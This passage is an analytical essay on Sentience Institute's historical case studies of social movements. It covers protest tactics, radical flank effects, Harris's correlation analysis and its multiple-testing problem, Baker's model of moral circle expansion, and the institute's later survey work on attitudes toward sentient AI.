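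Harris discussed these trade-offs with Laila Kassam in a Sentience Institute podcast interview, *Laila Kassam of Animal Think Tank on popular protest movements, mass arrests* (2020). Kassam co-founded Animal Think Tank, a British group that wants to build a mass movement for animals. She defended polarising actions, arguing that they inevitably push some people away but that what matters is attracting more. Harris agreed that the net effect was the right test and applied it to recruitment as well. If mass arrests bring in ten activists the next day but put off fifty in the longer term, Harris argued, the tactic has failed unless the timing is crucial. Neither had data on how many people arrests put off.

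Kassam's favourite example was hardly confrontational. In October 2019 Animal Rebellion, which her organisation helped to start, occupied Smithfield meat market in London. About 1,500 people took part, by the group's count. The organisers had negotiated with the market beforehand and presented a hopeful picture of a plant-based future, and there was only one arrest. Kassam attributed the friendly press coverage to this approach.

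### Is attention worth having?

One of SI's main arguments for confrontation is that it draws public attention to an issue. In 2021 Harris advised the movement to give less priority to attracting attention. The case studies gave weak evidence that high issue salience (a lot of public attention) can make laws harder to pass. He suspected the problem was worse for unpopular laws, because opponents are more likely to organise against something they have heard about, but he had no direct evidence for this. Research on lobbying was mixed. The advice fits his suggestion that advocates should sometimes bypass public opinion, and is about as uncertain.

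The Animal Rebellion campaigner who had questioned that suggestion also challenged this one. His group had won more than 150 media mentions with a single action, and he believed that Extinction Rebellion, a climate group that uses civil disobedience, had substantially changed British opinion for about £500,000. Harris replied that opinion had already been moving that way and that the jump might fade without repeated exposure, but it impressed him enough to change his view slightly.

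Polling that Sentience Institute cites shows the same jump. The share of UK voters who named the environment among their top three issues rose from around 17% to 27% by the 2019 election. Pollsters pointed to Extinction Rebellion's protests as one cause, though Greta Thunberg's school strikes were in the news at about the same time. More importantly, the question measures only salience. It shows that protest can win attention, which Harris had not denied, but not that attention leads to the laws protesters want. According to Harris, whether it does depends on the coverage. Publicity about genetically modified food, for example, turned people against it, which suited the activists but not the companies developing it.

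### Radical flanks

A protest may also change how people see the rest of the movement. A radical flank effect is the effect a movement's radical wing has on support for its moderates. It is positive if the radicals make the moderates seem more reasonable by comparison, as Faunalytics' *Tactics From Social Movements* describes, and negative if the public blames the moderates for what the radicals do.

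Most of the evidence in SI's Summary that bears on radical flanks suggests they do harm, though the Summary has no separate debate on them. SI warned that confrontation might lead people to associate careful advocates with groups that use gimmicks or violence. It also quoted Harris's anti-abortion study, which suggested that when a movement endorses both disruptive and violent tactics, the public may link the two. Bombings and murders made even ordinary protests outside clinics look threatening. In the podcast, Kassam was more hopeful, saying that lobbyists, corporate campaigners and mass protesters can strengthen one another. Harris took no firm position on that.

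Experiments give some support for a positive effect. Faunalytics' *The Influence Of Radical Flanks On Social Movement Support* covers two studies. In the first, the presence of a radical group increased support for the moderate group, and people's identification with it, by more than it harmed the radicals. In the second, researchers randomly assigned 455 Americans to read a nonviolent, a radical or a violent version of a fake newspaper article about a campaign to ban fracking in a Utah county. Each version described a main group, Green Uintah, and a flank group, Stop Fracking. This design isolates the effect of tactics well, but it measures first reactions to unfamiliar groups, whereas animal advocates have existing reputations and their protests go on for years.

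Matthew Feinberg and colleagues, whose work SI cites, found in three experiments that extreme protest tactics reduced support for a cause because people identified less with the movement. This finding and the seemingly opposite results above can both hold if people turn away from the radicals while warming to a moderate group they see as separate. The effect on the whole movement would then depend on whether the moderates gain more support than the radicals lose, and on which group is better placed to win changes.

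The relationship between moderates and radicals may also matter. The work summarised in Faunalytics' *Exploring Animal Advocacy And The ‘Radical Flank Effect’* suggests that when they compete, each makes progress largely independently. When they cooperate, moderates can distinguish themselves more easily, but the risk of repression grows. The finding that cooperation helps moderates distinguish themselves is in tension with Harris's anti-abortion evidence, where endorsing both kinds of tactics blurred the difference between moderates and radicals. Moderates may benefit from coordinating with disruptive groups but still be wise to keep their distance from violent ones.

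Researchers are more confident about the effects of violence than about those of disruption. Animal Ask's *Choosing Tactics* found that the evidence on disruptive tactics was unclear but that violent ones were less effective or counterproductive. The political scientist Omar Wasow, whom SI also cites, found that white Americans living near nonviolent Black-led protests in the 1960s became more likely to vote Democratic, while those near violent protests became less likely to. He estimated that Hubert Humphrey would probably have won the 1968 presidential election without the violent protests. The Demerara uprising, by contrast, seems to have made British opinion more sympathetic, but those rebels were fighting their own enslavement, and animal advocates could not expect the same response.

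## Do the lessons carry over to new movements, including advocacy for artificial minds?

Lessons from the campaign against slavery can help animal advocates only if the same tactics have similar effects in both movements. Sentience Institute's rule, which Harris restated in 2021, was that one movement's history can suggest tactics but deserves little weight as evidence, because what worked there may not work elsewhere. Under the same rule, a correlation that recurs across movements and contexts may deserve significant weight, even if each instance is doubtful.

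Harris (2021) described a lesson that did not recur in a second movement in *Social Movement Case Studies Methodology*. SI's anti-abortion study suggested that a movement can gain substantial resources by aligning itself with the leaders of a well-organised group, as abortion's opponents did with churches. Harris looked for the same effect in the anti-death penalty movement and found that formal alignment with religious leaders may bring little support from them or their communities.

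### Choosing comparable movements

Harris listed nine features that affect how well a movement's lessons transfer to SI's priorities, which are farmed animals and future beings such as sentient AI. Five of them, with his examples, were:

| Feature | More like SI's priority movements | Less like them |
|---|---|---|
| Led by allies or by the intended beneficiaries | Anti-abortion | Modern US civil rights |
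| How recent the events are | Anti-death penalty | British antislavery |
| How similar the beneficiaries are to the audience | Wildlife preservation | Feminism |
| How much the practice is part of daily life | Fair Trade | Anti-death penalty |
| Whether the change is unprecedented | Children's rights | Anti-abortion |

Three of SI's five subjects appear in the right-hand column. The British antislavery movement is old, executions are not part of most people's lives, and opponents of abortion wanted to restore an earlier state of affairs. No past movement matches on every feature, so choosing cases involved what Harris called a "subjective weighting of many factors".

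SI gave a lot of weight to who led a movement. Animals cannot organise a strike or a march, so SI preferred ally-led movements, meaning those led mainly by people other than their intended beneficiaries. This is largely why the US civil rights, gay rights and Indian independence movements ranked low. Harris thought Extinction Rebellion might have suffered from ignoring the difference between ally-led movements and those led by their beneficiaries. Its co-founder Roger Hallam claimed in 2019 that successful episodes of civil resistance last three to six months, and the group's handbook cited the suffragettes and the civil rights movement as precedents. Harris judged that after three years of intermittent protest, the group had arguably achieved one of its three goals. But he offered the difference in leadership as only one possible explanation, and many ally-led campaigns also take longer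 than their founders hope.

SI's preference for similar movements conflicts with its rule of inference. Lessons from similar movements are more likely to transfer to animals, but a recurring pattern is more convincing when the movements differ. Five studies are too few to include many movements of both kinds.

To save time, SI relied mostly on existing work by historians and social scientists, and used primary sources only to fill gaps. Its researchers usually tried to show that a factor had probably contributed to an outcome, without estimating how much, because nobody can rerun history with one tactic removed. Harris therefore treated a movement's success as only weak evidence for the tactics it had used. The researchers also began with hypotheses, such as the view that welfare reforms create momentum, but did not set them out formally, which left more room to read a history as confirming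 what they already believed.

### Scoring the movements

For *Key Lessons*, Harris combined SI's five studies with Animal Charity Evaluators' studies of children's rights and environmentalism, international studies of antislavery and climate change, and Włodzimierz Gogłoza's study of US antislavery. He scored the US and European movements separately for both slavery and the death penalty. That would make about ten movements, if he counted climate change separately from environmentalism.

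Harris scored the movements on 43 metrics, in whole or half points. He averaged four of these to get an overall success score: changes in institutions, individual behaviour and public opinion, and acceptance by the institutions the movement targeted. Other metrics recorded his rough impression of how each movement divided its resources among tactics, and where it stood on choices such as whether to be confrontational.

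He then compared pairs of metrics using Spearman's correlation, which ranks the movements on each metric and measures how well the two rankings agree. When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of movements and *d* is the difference between a movement's two ranks. The result runs from −1, when one ranking reverses the other, to 1, when they are identical. Harris counted a correlation as significant if *p* < 0.05, meaning that one at least as strong would appear less than 5% of the time if the two metrics were unrelated. With ten movements, ρ has to be at least about 0.65 in either direction.

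### How many correlations were luck?

On 2 July 2021 Michael St. Jules, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether Harris had adjusted for the number of tests he ran, and Harris had not. Forty-three metrics can form 43 × 42 / 2 = 903 pairs. Harris did not test all of them, and he does not say in his post how many he tested.

St. Jules assumed at least 40 tests. If the metrics in 40 independent tests were all unrelated, about two tests would come out significant by chance (40 × 0.05), and the probability of at least one would be about 87%. The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 40 = 0.00125 here. With ten movements, a correlation would have to be around 0.9 to pass. St. Jules thought Harris's *p*-values looked higher than 0.01, so an adjustment would probably have left no significant results.

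The Bonferroni correction is strict, so a correlation that fails it may still be real. St. Jules suggested a less strict check, reporting what share of all the tests were significant. A share well above 5% would suggest that some of the relationships were not due to chance. He also noted that a sceptic could conclude from the lack of significant results after correction that such an analysis tells us little until someone tests the same hypotheses on new data.

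Harris replied that the analysis was exploratory and that, as far as he knew, researchers don't usually adjust in such work. SI's staff had debated whether to use statistics at all with so few data points. Harris had left out a few significant correlations that he thought were probably spurious. In a footnote to the post, he described the statistics as one input that helped clarify his thinking, rather than the main basis for choosing the lessons.

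This is a fair reason to run the tests but a weak one to rely on their results. The scoring also has a problem that no statistical correction would fix. Harris scored both the tactics and the success of each movement, already knowing how it had turned out. If he tended to remember successful movements as having done more public education, education would correlate with success even if it had no effect. A second person could have scored the tactics without knowing the outcomes, though that would be hard with movements as famous as antislavery.

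The doubts apply mainly to the correlations, such as the negative one between corporate campaigns and success. Harris reached other conclusions by reading the histories and noting what recurred. For example, his warning about the side effects of reforms is based on events in particular movements, so it would be just as strong without the scores.

### Borrowed case studies

Some of the histories were of uncertain quality. Animal Charity Evaluators had launched a social movements project with much the same plan SI later followed, to publish case studies one at a time and then look for patterns across them. Research interns did most of the work, usually in about three months, which some of them felt was too short for a satisfactory study.

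Animal Charity Evaluators ended the project while setting its research priorities for 2018, roughly three years before *Key Lessons*. It had found that the studies varied in quality, lacked the resources to improve them and no longer expected to write the planned synthesis. Its *Social Movement Analysis* web page still lists the archived studies, with a notice that the project no longer represents the quality of its current research.

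The evaluator did not name the weaker studies, and still thought that understanding other movements might be vital. The environmentalism study was also a sensible one to borrow, because environmentalists, like animal advocates, speak for those without political power and ask consumers to change their habits. But children's rights was one of the most successful movements in Harris's comparison, and he used it to illustrate the correlations for both education and corporate campaigns. Because he compared about ten movements, a mistake about one could noticeably change either result.

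### Will the moral circle keep growing?

Even a reliable lesson about tactics would not show that societies will eventually include animals or artificial minds. In the Summary, Sentience Institute calls it "unclear" whether moral circle expansion is easier or harder than other kinds of social change. It quotes Harris's view that expansion depends heavily on slow, indirect factors such as education, wealth and how much people gain by exploiting others. He once thought this made the process harder to influence, but came to consider the point less important. He thought expansion might be easier if a few people end up shaping a technology such as superintelligence, because advocates might then have to persuade only those people rather than a whole society.

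The Summary also includes a more pessimistic argument, which SI lists as a reason to invest in food technology. The moral circle may stabilize once it includes everyone whose inclusion benefits the powerful, leaving out those who would be a net burden. Including women brought economic growth, and cooperation between ethnic groups reduced violence. Powerful humans would gain nothing comparable from including chickens, fish or grasshoppers. If so, past expansions are a poor basis for predicting the next one.

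Baker's *What helped the voiceless?* (2020) examined a similar idea through history, mainly the abolition of slavery and the extension of voting rights to poorer people. It proposed a model in which one group decides whether to include another, mostly by weighing what it would materially gain or lose. The group is more likely to exclude others if exploiting them is profitable, including them is expensive or its values are hostile to them. It is more likely to include them if they can resist, if they would make useful allies, if its values are inclusive or if other societies apply pressure.

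In *[Short Version] What Helped the Voiceless?*, Baker gave examples of each. Britain abolished its slave trade two to three years after rebels in Haiti forced Napoleon's troops to retreat, and passed emancipation one to two years after a huge slave rebellion in Jamaica. Rulers in central and eastern Europe ended serfdom because they thought it weakened their armies. US frontier states that needed settlers were early to extend the vote. Baker suggested that values often changed afterwards, once the newly included people could spread new values and the businesses that had depended on excluding them were gone.

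Baker concluded that the prospects for future generations and other completely powerless groups were "not very bright", but one of the examples is more hopeful. Laws against cruelty to children passed soon after organisations began campaigning for them, and the early campaigners seem to have had strongly humanitarian motives. Baker's explanation was that protecting children from cruelty (as distinct from child labour) required little sacrifice. Allies may therefore succeed when including a group doesn't require others to give up much. For farmed animals, this supports developing good substitutes for meat, so that people have less to give up.

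Baker was not a professional historian and did the research over a summer. The model also fits the cases partly because Baker built it from them. Harris mainly objected to the choice of cases, because people demanding the vote were acting for themselves, so their history is weak evidence of how ally-led movements fare. Baker largely agreed, but replied that allies had seldom brought about democracy, and that this suggests empathy achieves little when a lot of money is at stake. Harris became slightly less optimistic about further moral circle expansion as a result.

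The two projects are not entirely independent, because Harris's *Key Lessons* cites Baker's account of antislavery. But SI studied what campaigners did, while Baker asked what made the powerful give way, which leaves campaigners with less of the credit. SI and Baker agree that policy can change before public values do.

It is unclear where artificial minds fit in Baker's model. If sentient AI systems did profitable work, their owners would have a strong reason to deny them protection, as farmers do with animals. But unlike farmed animals, AI systems might also become useful allies or be able to resist. They might then gain protection because of their power, with or without human advocates.

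### Professionals first

*Key Lessons* mainly advises people who want to protect artificial minds to build a credible, professional movement before a mass one. Harris reasoned that much of the work would concern technical subjects, on which politicians pay less attention to public opinion. He supported the advice with three comparisons.

The first comparison was between two periods of the US anti-death penalty movement. Early in the twentieth century, campaigners began with grassroots efforts in the states, then turned to centralised litigation, which won only a temporary victory in *Furman*. The recent push for a moratorium on executions was fairly successful. European political institutions, the American Bar Association and Supreme Court justices drove it, and grassroots groups joined later. But professionals also ran the earlier litigation, so the earlier period is not a clear case of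 a mass movement failing. Much else also changed in the decades between the two periods.

Harris next compared Britain with the United States. Members of Parliament led the British Abolition Committee, and some of the first ally-led antislavery work took place in the courts. The movement built on this base to mobilise the public. The American Anti-Slavery Society seems to have had less professional leadership and to have started with mass persuasion. Its rapid growth at first brought no gains for enslaved people. But the countries differed in much more than the order of their tactics. Baker's work suggests that slavery in the US South was so profitable that it ended only after the government there was violently replaced.

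The third comparison looked at the two sides of the US abortion debate. The anti-abortion movement seems to have been more focused on the public than its opponents were at several points when it suffered major defeats. Sentience Institute calls this evidence "weak" in the Summary.

In all three comparisons, causation could also run the other way, because lawyers and politicians may join a cause once it looks winnable. The advice is still reasonable as a precaution, since a small movement can expand later but may struggle to recover from a bad first impression. Harris admitted that it would be unclear when to open up to the public. He also listed tactics that the new movements had hardly tried, including consumer action and pressure on companies, but warned that some might be premature or never possible.

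### From history to surveys

In 2021, Sentience Institute was still applying its historical method to artificial minds through a case study of how academics came to discuss "robot rights", which it hoped would offer lessons for the artificial sentience movement. But much of its other work was already psychological. A review of 294 academic works on the moral consideration of artificial entities found few empirical studies by social scientists, a gap the institute planned to help fill. One early experiment tested whether encouraging people to take the perspective of a farmed pig or an artificial entity changed their moral attitudes, and found no overall effect.

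SI's largest project on the subject is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) presents results from 3,500 people in nationally representative US samples in 2021 and 2023. It uses "digital minds" to mean AI systems that appear to have mental faculties such as reasoning, emotion and agency. When announcing the paper's publication, Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli (2025) described concern for the welfare of AI as "surprisingly high". This concern rose significantly between the two years.

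Opinion on farmed animals moved less. According to Sentience Institute, opposition to animal farming was stable between 2017 and 2020, and the number of people who considered it one of the most important social issues fell from 2017 to 2019. Farmed animals had an established movement throughout, while advocacy for artificial minds had barely begun. The comparison covers only a few years and two different surveys, but it suggests that moral concern can grow for reasons largely unrelated to campaigning, such as people's increasing experience with chatbots.

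By January 2026 SI had shifted its attention almost entirely to AI. In *2025 End of Year Summary*, Pauketat (2026) named digital minds as the institute's focus, although SI was still collecting data for its survey on animals and food. Its researchers had run another wave of the AIMS survey, mapped how people perceive the minds and moral standing of 14 kinds of AI and 12 other entities, and interviewed frequent users of ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika. Pauketat did not mention the historical case studies or any plans for new ones.

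SI has not withdrawn the lessons, and the newer work does not replace them. Surveys can't show whether advocates should approach professionals or the public first, but they can show how many people care about AI welfare and whether the assumptions behind the advice still hold. Harris expected artificial sentience to be largely a technical subject. Pauketat describes people forming social and emotional relationships with AI systems, which could make artificial sentience the kind of moral issue on which politicians listen to voters.

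The AIMS researchers also study support for a ban on developing sentient AI, a policy with no close parallel in the case studies. Opponents of slavery or the death penalty wanted to free or spare people who already existed. People worried about artificial minds might prefer not to create them, and the case studies offer little guidance on how to campaign for that.
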